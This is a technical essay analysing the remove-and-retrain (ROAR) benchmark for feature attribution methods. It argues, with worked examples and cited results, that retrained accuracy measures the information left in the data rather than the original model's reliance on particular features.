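# What remove-and-retrain tests measure: information left in the data versus the original model's reliance

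## How remove-and-retrain works and why it was introduced

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is a procedure for comparing feature attribution methods, which score each part of a model's input by its importance to the model's output. An experimenter removes the parts that a method scores highest, trains a new model on what is left, and takes a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the scores were right. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to fix a flaw in an older test that needs much less computation. ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a ROAR comparison in support of a new attribution method.

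### Feature attribution and its missing ground truth

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "car". A feature attribution method takes the classifier f and an image x and returns a number for every pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write these numbers as a vector φ(f, x) that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features, here the pixels. People usually view this vector as a heatmap over the image. Features can also be the words of a text or the columns of a table.

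Methods differ in how they compute the numbers. The simplest uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path from a reference image, often all black, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient backwards through the network, layer by layer, and discards negative values along the way. The results often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the explanations ranked the features in the same order.

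Nobody can settle such a conflict by checking against a known right answer. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation.

Human judgement is a poor substitute. An experimenter can check whether a heatmap falls inside a box that an annotator has drawn around the car in a photograph, but a classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses this example to show that a heatmap would score lower for correctly highlighting the road.

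### The deletion test

The remaining option is to experiment on the model. If a method has found the pixels that matter, destroying them should damage the prediction more than destroying other pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test for image classifiers. They used each heatmap to rank the regions of an image from most to least relevant, overwrote the regions one by one with random pixel values, and recorded how far the classifier's score for its predicted class fell after each step. They overwrote 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area, and tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

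Their summary figure is the drop in score averaged over all steps and images, so a method does better if it ranks the damaging regions early. They used a random ordering of the regions as the baseline. They left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so every number in the test came from the same models whose heatmaps they were judging.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the form of the test that later work commonly uses. They plot the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Both versions are deletion tests, which remove features at test time and score the original model without retraining it. The original model is the trained model whose behaviour the attribution is supposed to explain.

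### Distribution shift

Removing pixels from an image means replacing them with some fill value, and the model responds to that value too. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a model might classify an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon.

This difficulty is an example of distribution shift. Standard machine learning assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Here the model was trained on ordinary photographs, and photographs full of grey holes are a different kind of data. When accuracy falls on them, the experimenter cannot tell whether the holes removed something the model needed or the model just responds badly to holes.

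Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with ResNet-50, a widely used image classification network, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. The network reached 76.68% accuracy on unaltered test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the same network's accuracy fell to about 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, averaged over five runs.

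Training cannot recover information that is absent from the data, so the altered images must still have held enough to classify nearly two thirds of them correctly. Lost information can therefore account for at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points by which the first network's accuracy fell. The pixels were also removed in random order, so the fall owed nothing to any attribution method, yet it looks much like one that would count as evidence of a good method in a deletion test.

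Changing the fill value does not solve the problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than fifteen attribution methods and a range of fill values, including noise, blur-like local averages and single colours. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill. They also proved that this can happen with linear models, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero, but the plain gradient is among the best instead when the fill is added uniform noise. In their experiments with neural networks, the fills that removed information well tended to produce images far from the training data, and the fills that kept images close to that data left information behind.

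### The ROAR procedure

Hooker and colleagues argued that a fill value is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it as uninformative. They proposed removing features from the training data in the same way and training a new model on the modified data.

1. Train the original model on the unaltered data.
2. With the attribution method under test, score every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as in the test set.
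3. Rank the pixels within each image by their scores.
4. Choose a fraction t, and replace the top t of the pixels in each image with the channel mean, that is, the average red, green and blue values. The 2019 study used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. Train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average, because training runs differ by chance.
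6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with control rankings that owe nothing to the original model, and compare.

The model that comes out of step 5 is the retrained model. A larger fall in its accuracy counts as a better attribution.

The two controls were random pixel removal and a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges, where brightness changes sharply. Unlike the controls, attribution methods have access to the trained network's weights, so a method that fails to beat the controls has shown no benefit from that access.

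The reverse procedure, keep-and-retrain (KAR), keeps the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest, so a smaller fall in accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues ran it alongside ROAR and found that it distinguished between the methods far less clearly. Other researchers have used the same idea in a different setting, training a new model on only the features an explanation selects. The catalogue of evaluation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists seven such papers from 2019 to 2023.

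ROAR takes a lot of computation. A deletion test needs scores for some test images and a few passes through a trained model, while ROAR needs scores for the whole training set and then a full training run for each method, fraction and repetition. The 2019 study used three image collections, ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). ROAR and KAR together required 540 altered datasets and, at five training runs per dataset, 2,700 trained networks.

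### What the 2019 study found

The main result was that the best-known methods performed poorly. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, that Hooker and colleagues report for the retrained models. Under ROAR, a lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Pixels removed by | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
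| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, except that guided backpropagation had a small edge at 10%, and all three did clearly worse at the higher fractions. The gap was wider on Birdsnap, where removing 90% of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 38.12%, and choosing them by integrated gradients left 60.30%.

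The methods in the last two rows of the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, combine several estimates. Both compute an attribution for each of fifteen copies of the image, each with different random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the fifteen results, and VarGrad takes their variance. The extra computation did not improve the original SmoothGrad, which averages the raw values. On Food 101, the retrained model kept 83.14% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients, compared with 84.54% on intact images.

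The researchers were unsure why squaring made such a large difference and left the explanation to future work. They observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to blank out whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

ROAR produced these results in 2019, and the ranking is now disputed. Cai and colleagues think the standard methods failed because of a distortion in the test.

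### Reliance, remaining information and mutual information

The dispute turns on a few quantities that ordinary talk of "importance" runs together.

Reliance is how much the original model's outputs depend on a feature. Measuring it requires changing that feature while keeping the model fixed. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) swap the values of one feature between examples, so that the feature no longer tells the model anything about the label. They then divide the model's average error after the swap by its average error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the swap doubles the error.

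Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it involves no model. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left once the feature X is known. In a collection of photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Suppose a watermark appears on three quarters of the cat pictures and one quarter of the dog pictures. Checking for the watermark lets someone guess the animal correctly 75% of the time and reduces the uncertainty to about 0.81 bits, so the watermark and the label share about 0.19 bits of mutual information. A classifier that uses only the shape of the ears would still have a reliance of 1 on the watermark, which is the value for no reliance.

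Remaining information is how well the best model that training can find predicts the label from the altered data. It is close to mutual information, but limited to what such a model can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but be useless to a reader who cannot break the code. The paper therefore replaces entropy (H) with the lowest expected prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any model in a chosen family can reach. ROAR instead measures plain accuracy and uses a single architecture. Its result is a lower bound on the remaining information, because a better training run might extract more.

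Hooker and colleagues checked their method on a small artificial dataset that illustrates the difference between reliance and remaining information. Each example has sixteen features, produced by the formula x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, and the label is whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain information about z. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They concluded that the deletion test had made a useless ranking look good and that ROAR had correctly identified it as useless.

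The formula also allows a less favorable reading of the comparison. The noise term dη enters all sixteen features, and in the four informative ones it is typically much larger than the signal. A least-squares model can use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it, so it will generally give them weight. Deleting them then hurts the original model, which relies on them. A model retrained without them can instead cancel most of the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The ranking that is worst at identifying which features carry information about the label therefore need not be worst at identifying which features the original model uses.

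Before the ROAR paper appeared, a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked in a report that is now public, "What is actually being measured by ROAR?" The reviewer wrote that attribution sets out to explain an existing model, whereas ROAR trains many new ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the original and retrained models are not the same, but the two are easy to confuse. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes a ROAR comparison on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where accuracy after retraining fell to roughly 30% once half the pixels were removed. The paper takes its method's lead in this comparison as proof that the method best identifies the features "essential for the model's decision-making process". That phrase seems to refer to the original model, but the 30% is the accuracy of a retrained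 one.

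## What the retrained accuracy shows about the original model

A ROAR score comes from a new model, trained after the attribution method was applied to the original one. If the new model's accuracy truly falls below the original's, then the original model was using something that the experimenter removed, but if accuracy holds, we can't conclude anything about what the original model used.

### How the original model enters the score

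ROAR uses the original model only to compute attribution scores. The experimenter turns these scores into a removal mask that marks which pixels to replace in each image, then trains a new network on the altered images. The new network's accuracy depends on those images and their labels, the architecture and the training settings. Two original models that produced the same masks would therefore get the same ROAR score, apart from chance differences between training runs, even if they worked in completely different ways.

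Song, Cha and Seo (2023) draw this as a causal graph in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. The image X and a variable Z, which stands for the original model and the attribution method, both affect the attribution map. The map determines the mask, and the mask and the image determine the altered image X′. Z affects X′ only through the map. Low accuracy after retraining indicates that X′ holds little information about the label, but Song and colleagues point out that a map can produce this result without being informative about the model.

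The proof uses examples with two features, X1 and X2, which are independent fair coin tosses. The label equals X1. A variable Z, which is either 1 or 2, determines which feature the map scores higher, and ROAR removes that feature. Removing X1 removes all information about the label, so no retrained model can beat 50% accuracy. Removing X2 leaves X1 in the data, so a retrained model reaches 100%.

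A fixed rule can process the map by adding the two scores, then giving the total to X1 and slightly less than the total to X2. The total is the same for both values of Z, so the processed map is always the same and contains no information about Z. It always ranks X1 first, so ROAR removes X1 and the map gets the best possible score. If the original model is a bad one that outputs X2, an accurate map ranks X2 first and gets the worst possible score, while the processed map, which would be the same for any model, still gets the best.

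Song and colleagues found something similar with photographs. They smoothed attribution maps in two ways, with a Gaussian blur and by replacing each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model to the map. Yet in 81 comparisons across three image datasets, the blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them and the neighbourhood maximum lowered it in 74. Under ROAR, lower retrained accuracy counts as an improvement in the map. Some of the differences were small.

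### Two identical features

A smaller example completely separates the original model's reliance from the information left in the data. Suppose a dataset has two binary features, A and B, that both always equal the label, and the labels are split evenly between 0 and 1. One model outputs A and ignores B, while another outputs B and ignores A. Both have perfect accuracy on intact data, so we can't tell them apart by that accuracy.

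If we replace A with 0 in every example, the model that reads A always outputs 0 and is right half the time, while the model that reads B is unaffected. These deletion-test results match what each model relies on. ROAR instead trains a new model on the altered data, in which only B varies. The new model learns to output B and reaches 100% accuracy, whichever original model the experimenter wants to explain.

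| Accuracy, per cent | Original model reads A | Original model reads B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 100 | 100 |
| A removed, original model kept (deletion test) | 50 | 100 |
| A removed, new model trained (ROAR) | 100 | 100 |

An attribution method that gives all the importance to A is right about the model that reads A and wrong about the model that reads B, but it gets the same poor ROAR score for both. A method that marked both features as important would be wrong about both models, since each uses only one feature. It would still get a better score, because removing both features lowers the retrained accuracy to 50%.

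In 2019, the NeurIPS reviewer who asked what ROAR measures raised a version of this problem with Hooker and colleagues. The reviewer's example was decoy MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with extra pixels in the corners that reveal the label. A network trained on it may learn to rely only on the corners. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would give a map that correctly showed this a worse score than a map that also highlighted the digit. The two-feature example implies that it would, as long as the corners and the digit are each enough to predict the label. If only the corners are removed, a new network can learn to use the digit, and accuracy holds. ROAR would therefore give the less accurate map the better score when someone most needs to know that a network has learned the wrong thing.

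Exact copies are rare in real data, but partial correlation produces the same effect by degrees.

### The defence by cases

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early workshop paper on ROAR, describe the new models as a way to "measure the change to model behavior". That wording passes over the fact that the behaviour belongs to different models. In the 2019 version Hooker and colleagues concede the difference but argue that the result is meaningful anyway, by going through what can happen when an experimenter removes inputs and retrains:

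- Accuracy drops. They consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model, which speaks well of the attribution.
- Accuracy holds because the inputs were useless to the model. This includes inputs with information in a form that the model cannot exploit, such as a non-linear relationship when the model is linear. ROAR then behaves as intended.
- Accuracy holds because of redundancy, meaning that other inputs carry the same information. They maintain that ROAR can detect this, and rely on their artificial dataset of sixteen features to show it.

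The argument that a drop in accuracy shows the original model relied on the removed feature is nearly right, but the drop has to be measured from the original model's own accuracy. Suppose that feature A always equals the label and that a weaker feature, C, matches the label in 75% of examples. An original model that uses only C is 75% accurate, and a new model trained without A also reaches 75%, so there is no drop. A new model trained on intact data, however, would learn to use A and score 100%. An experimenter who used that score as the baseline would record a drop of 25 points and attribute it to A, which the original model never used.

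This probably makes little difference in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, because the baseline networks and the original one were trained similarly. They are still not identical, since the attributions for each dataset came from one stored network, while the baseline accuracies for Birdsnap and Food 101 are averages over ten training runs.

The argument about useless inputs works when the architecture prevents a model from using a feature. If a linear model cannot exploit a feature, a retrained linear model cannot either. But a model can also use a feature that doesn't help predict the label. In the coin example, the bad model depends entirely on X2, yet a retrained model loses no accuracy when X2 is removed. Retrained accuracy is therefore evidence only about whether a feature helps predict the label, not about whether the original model uses it.

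ROAR detects redundancy in one sense. In the two-feature example, removing A leaves accuracy at 100%, and removing B as well lowers it to 50%. The experimenter learns that A and B duplicate each other in the data, but not which of them the original model was using. The attribution was meant to show the latter. Until the last copy is removed, the accuracy curve is also as flat as it would be for useless inputs.

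A remark in the 2018 paper suggests that Hooker and colleagues wanted attributions to identify redundant information in the images. They took the high accuracy after random removal as a sign that the images contained many redundancies, and added that the standard methods were "no better than a random guess at identifying them". But a method that explains an existing model need not identify redundancies that the model does not use. One reviewer of Hooker and colleagues in 2019 summarised their position as the view that important information is whatever a classifier can use to predict the correct label. Their defence is consistent under that definition, because an attribution should then flag every copy of the information. However, "a classifier" here means any classifier of the given type, so the definition describes the information left in the data and not the original model's reliance on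 it.

### The exception for decision stumps

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a case where ROAR fails. A decision stump predicts from a single feature, so if either of two features would work, it uses one and ignores the other. A truthful ranking puts the feature the stump uses first and may put the other last. As in the two-feature example, the retrained stump can switch to the other feature, so accuracy holds for a long time and, they note, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one.

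The ROAR paper limits this problem to models that don't allow all features to contribute to a prediction. It argues that ROAR remains valid for linear models, neural networks, and any other model that does. But a model can allow a feature to contribute and still barely use it. A linear model fitted to the two-feature data by gradient descent from zero weights will divide its reliance equally between A and B, which supports the paper's claim. If B is recorded on a scale ten times smaller, however, the same procedure gives A about 99% of the contribution, because each feature's share grows with the square of its scale. Removing A would then ruin the original model's predictions, while a retrained model could recover by giving B a larger weight.

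Hooker and colleagues offer two remedies. For stumps, they recommend recomputing the attributions after each round of retraining. After A is removed, the new stump uses B, the new attribution identifies B, and removing B lowers accuracy as expected. The test then evaluates attributions for a series of stumps, and only the first is the original model.

The other remedy applies to models that select features explicitly, such as a linear model trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The experimenter knows which inputs the original model ignores and can withhold them from the new models too. This solves the two-feature problem. For the model that reads A, the experimenter withholds B throughout, so removing A lowers accuracy to 50%. The remedy works because a linear model's zero weights show which inputs it ignores. A deep network's weights don't show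 this directly, and the attribution method is supposed to supply that information.

### What a fall in accuracy proves

The sound part of the defence can be stated exactly. Write f for the original model, X for the intact input, X′ for the altered input and Y for the label. Suppose that the altered input is enough to work out f's output, so that some rule g satisfies g(X′) = f(X) for every example. Then g is right whenever f is right:

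P(g(X′) = Y) = P(f(X) = Y)

The best possible model on the altered data is at least as accurate as g, and therefore at least as accurate as f.

If the best model on the altered data is less accurate than the original model f, then no rule g can reproduce f's outputs from the altered data. So there must be two examples that look identical after the removal but get different outputs from f. These examples can differ only in features that the experimenter removed from at least one of them. Changing those features changes f's output, so f was using at least one of them.

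When accuracy holds, no comparable conclusion about f follows. In the two-feature example, f outputs A and does not use B, but the rule "output B" reproduces f perfectly from the altered data because A and B coincide there. Accuracy can also hold when no rule reproduces f. If A and B each agree with the label 90% of the time but err on different examples, a model that uses B is as accurate as one that uses A, although the two often disagree. Because the masks come from f, their shape can also give the new model clues to the label that the remaining pixels do not contain.

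The original model is one of the models that can be run on the altered data, so its accuracy there cannot exceed the best model's. Whenever the best accuracy falls below the original level, the original model's accuracy falls at least as far. So if the question is only whether the original model used anything in the removed pixels, retraining with ROAR will never detect reliance that the deletion test misses.

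Retraining answers the objection that the original model merely reacted badly to grey pixels. The two examples in the derivation are unaltered, and f treats them differently because of their real content.

### When training falls short

The derivation applies to the best possible model on the altered data, but the experimenter only has the model that training produced. If training does badly, accuracy falls even though the information is still in the data.

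If the original model ignores the removed features, it gives the same output on an altered example as on the intact one, so its weights would achieve the original accuracy on the altered data. If the retrained model's accuracy is lower, training has failed to find weights that good, even though the architecture allows them.

Suppose A is easy to learn and B is a subtle pattern, and the original model learned to use B during long training on a large dataset. An experimenter removes A and trains a new model from scratch on a smaller dataset. The new model does not learn B, so its accuracy is only 50%. The original model used B, but this result wrongly suggests that it used A.

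Milder training failures are harder to notice. Hooker and colleagues kept the training settings fixed for all altered versions of a dataset. Settings that suit intact photographs may work less well on mostly grey ones, and part of the measured fall in accuracy would then come from the settings. Training another network on intact data reveals a general weakness in the procedure, but not one that appears only with altered images. Running the original model on the altered data is an additional check that takes little compute. If the original model keeps its accuracy there and the retrained model does not, the retrained model has trained badly.

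### How little a genuine fall says

Even a real drop in accuracy is weak evidence for an attribution method, because almost any mask causes one. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, that Hooker and colleagues report after removing a tenth of the pixels and retraining.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| 10% at random | 72.65 | 60.11 | 80.66 |
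| 10% by the Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 59.73 | 81.17 |
| 10% scored highest by SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 42.88 | 79.29 |
| 10% scored lowest by SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.96 | 64.99 | 82.13 |

Accuracy was lower than with intact images on all three datasets, for every attribution method in the study and for both controls. It fell even when the experimenters removed the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two most successful methods, ranked as least important. Either those pixels held some information that the rest did not, or networks generally train slightly less well on altered images, and these results cannot show which. If lost information caused the drops, they show that the original network used something in a random tenth of the pixels, which is unsurprising.

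The derivation gives only a yes-or-no answer about the removed features as a group. It does not give an amount or rank the features by importance. Defenders of ROAR would answer that the comparison between methods matters most, but the derivation does not support their claim that a better attribution produces a larger fall in accuracy.

In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the examples show their label in feature A and again in its copy, B, while feature C is blank. In the other 20%, only C shows the label, and A and B are blank. The original model uses A and C but not B, so it is always right. It is then tested with one feature removed at a time. On examples where neither A nor C still shows the label, it is right half the time by chance.

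| Accuracy, per cent | Original model kept | New model trained |
|---|---|---|
| A removed | 60 | 100 |
| C removed | 90 | 90 |

The original model's accuracy falls 40 points without A and 10 without C, so it relies far more on A. After retraining, removing C lowers accuracy more than removing A does. The size of the drop after retraining depends on how well the remaining features can replace the removed one, and the original model has no effect on that.

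Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels from the photographs in CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Neither uses information about any model. One removes individual pixels at random, and the other removes a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
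| Random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy after retraining falls to 5.3% for the rectangle, against 62.0% for scattered pixels. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the mask. A rectangle removes whole structures, such as a bird's head, while removing scattered pixels leaves similar neighbours in place. If the rectangles had come from an attribution method, ROAR would have ranked that method far above random pixel removal, even though the rectangles are just as random and reveal as little about any network.

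### Familiar inputs and a different model

Hooker and colleagues introduced retraining because they thought distribution shift obscures the cause of a drop in accuracy. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question that reason in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because replacing features in the input changed the model's output. The output might have been different if the model had been trained on such inputs, but in that case "we would be talking about a different model".

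They criticize the general argument from distribution shift, and ROAR is only one of the responses to it that they discuss. Applied to ROAR, the point is that retraining replaces a measurement of the original model with a measurement of another model, rather than removing an error from the original measurement.

Hase and colleagues also worry about unfamiliar inputs, but they want to prepare the original model for them during its own training. In their example, someone trains the language model BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains its judgements by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in this training, so the model's response to it reflects its starting weights and design choices rather than what it learned from the data, which is what readers expect an explanation to show.

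They apply the same reasoning to EVAL-X, which evaluates explanations using a separate model trained on inputs with missing features. They warn that the separate model's scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that performs the task. They also note that ROAR can only process large sets of explanations at once. One accuracy figure covers the masks for an entire dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of any particular prediction is right.

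Altering the data changes what there is to learn, so what holds for the retrained networks cannot be assumed to hold for the original, even if networks with the same architecture and training data turn out much alike. A reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suggested testing part of this similarity by training two identical networks from different random seeds and comparing their importance estimates. Close agreement would be reassuring about networks trained on intact data, but it would not justify extending the conclusion to networks trained on altered data. Even if every network trained on intact data used A, a network trained without A would have to use B.

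Some researchers who use ROAR have described its result in these terms. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) present a way to generate the reference images that methods such as integrated gradients need, and they evaluate it with both a deletion test and ROAR. They write that the deletion test measures the particular model, whereas ROAR uses a series of retrained models and is "more of an indicator" of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset.

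Shih and colleagues compared ten combinations of attribution method and reference image on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the best combination depended on the test. Integrated gradients with a GANMEX reference came first in the deletion test but sixth under ROAR. Occlusion, a method that blanks out one feature at a time, came first under ROAR with the same kind of reference. This change in ranking cannot be attributed to retraining alone, because the tests also differed in other ways. In the deletion test, the researchers inverted pixel values and tracked the gap between two class scores, while for ROAR they trained classifiers on pairs of digits and measured accuracy.

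## Redundant and correlated features

When two features are exact copies, a retrained model can use one in place of the other without losing accuracy. Most real features overlap only partly, as neighbouring pixels or the words of a film review do. For a linear model, we can calculate how much overlap causes ROAR to rank features in the wrong order.

### Correlation in a linear model

Suppose that a quantity y depends on two features:

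y = x1 + 0.3·x3 + noise

Another feature, x2, is not in the formula but has correlation r with x1. All three features have mean 0 and variance 1, x3 is independent of the other two, and the noise is independent of all three. The original model has learned the formula exactly, so it predicts x1 + 0.3·x3 and does not use x2. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the noise, which is the lowest error any model can achieve.

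To measure reliance, we keep the model and set x1 to its mean, 0, in every example. Each prediction changes by x1, so the mean squared error rises by the variance of x1, which is 1. Doing the same to x3 raises the error by 0.3², or 0.09. By this measure, the model relies on x1 about eleven times as much as on x3. Swapping values between examples, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici do, would double both figures without changing their ratio.

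If we instead remove x1 and retrain, the best linear model predicts r·x2 + 0.3·x3. The squared error rises by 1 − r², the variance of the error in estimating x1 from x2. Removing x3 and retraining still raises the squared error by 0.09, because no other feature contains information about x3.

| Correlation r between x1 and x2 | Rise in error without x1, retrained | Rise in error without x3, retrained |
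|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.954 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.09 |

The two rises are equal when 1 − r² = 0.09, which gives r = √0.91, or about 0.954. Above that correlation, x3 appears more important than x1. The original model is the same in every row of the table, and only the correlation between x1 and a feature the model ignores changes.

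The same calculation works for any linear model with the best possible weights. If a feature has weight b and variance v, setting it to its mean raises the original model's error by b²v. Removing it and retraining raises the error by b²v(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear model can predict from the other features. Statisticians also use this retrained figure as an importance measure called leave-one-covariate-out importance. The factor 1 − R² depends only on the data, so two features the model relies on equally can have very different retrained figures.

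ROAR removes features cumulatively, which puts a faithful ranking at a further disadvantage. The table shows all six possible removal orders for the three features when r = 0.99. Under ROAR, a larger rise in error indicates a better ranking.

| Order of removal | Rise after one removal | Rise after two removals |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
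| x3, x2, x1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The order that matches the original model's reliance is x1, x3, x2. It ranks fifth of the six orders by the sum of the two rises. Both leading orders place x2, which the model does not use, ahead of x3, which it does. In a deletion test on the original model, with deleted features set to their mean, x1, x3, x2 ranks first.

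### Splitting credit between copies

A similar reversal occurs in classification when an attribution method assigns importance to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a dataset has evenly split binary labels and sixteen features. Two of the features, A and B, always equal the label, and the other fourteen are random noise. The original model uses only A. The experimenter removes the two highest-scored features from each example and retrains.

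A faithful method gives A a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. A is removed from every example, but fifteen features tie for second place. If the software breaks the tie at random, it removes B from one example in fifteen. The retrained model can only guess on those examples, and it reads B on the rest, so its accuracy is

14/15 + (1/15 × 1/2) = 29/30, or about 97%.

An unfaithful method gives A and B a score of ½ each. ROAR then removes both from every example, and accuracy falls to 50%. Under ROAR, the wrong attribution therefore scores 47 percentage points better than the right one. Removing more features closes the gap slowly. With k features removed, accuracy under the faithful method is 1 − (k − 1)/30, which is still 77% when half the features are gone.

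These figures depend on how the software breaks ties. If it goes by column position and B is the first of the tied columns, the faithful method also gets 50%. If B is the last, accuracy stays at 100% until the experimenter has removed all sixteen features. The same attribution can therefore get the best or the worst possible score. Exact ties are probably rarer in deep networks, but tiny differences in score may still determine the order of the features that a network barely uses.

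Some people would want B to receive credit. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, note that a model can have a discriminatory effect without taking race as an input, because other inputs are associated with race. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who argue that difficulties arise whether or not an attribution method may call an unused variable important. Crediting associated features is useful for investigating how a model's decisions affect different groups, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who asks which inputs would change the model's output.

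You cannot tell from the data which copy of a duplicated feature a model uses. *MCIR* (2026), which presents an attribution method for dependent features, makes the related point that statistical dependence alone cannot identify one of several exact duplicates as the "original". Choosing one to represent the others therefore requires an asymmetric rule or outside knowledge. The alternative is to score the duplicates as a group.

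### Can a late, sharp fall reveal redundancy?

Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that accuracy may not fall until the experimenter has removed every member of a redundant set. They propose measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop, which they believe would be easy to detect. Their example is an artificial dataset with sixteen features, four of them informative. Under the worst ranking, accuracy holds until only those four are left and then falls sharply.

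The flat part of that curve has a different cause. The twelve features removed first contain no information about the label, so they are not copies of anything informative. The graph's caption calls them "redundant", which blurs the distinction the test requires between redundant and uninformative features.

The shape of a retraining curve cannot distinguish a bad feature ranking from redundant features, as two simple datasets show. Each has sixteen features, which an experimenter removes in order from 1 to 16. In one dataset, feature 13 equals the label and the rest are noise. In the other, features 1 to 13 all equal the label and the last three are noise. Retrained accuracy on both is 100% until feature 13 is removed, and 50% afterwards. The removal order is a very poor ranking for any accurate model on the first dataset, but a correct one for a model on the second that averages the thirteen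 copies.

The remedy works better on the four informative features. Each one is the sum of a weak signal az/10, a shared noise term dη and a small noise term ε/10. With m informative features left, the best possible accuracy is ½ + arctan(√m)/π, assuming that ε is drawn separately for each feature, that the four nonzero entries of a all equal 1, and that the model can cancel the shared noise completely by using other features. This gives 85% with four features, 83% with three, 80% with two, 75% with one and 50% with none. If a ranking places the four together at the top, accuracy falls slowly as the first three are removed, then drops by 25 points when the last one is removed. Someone who already knew that these features were informative could conclude that they can largely replace one another.

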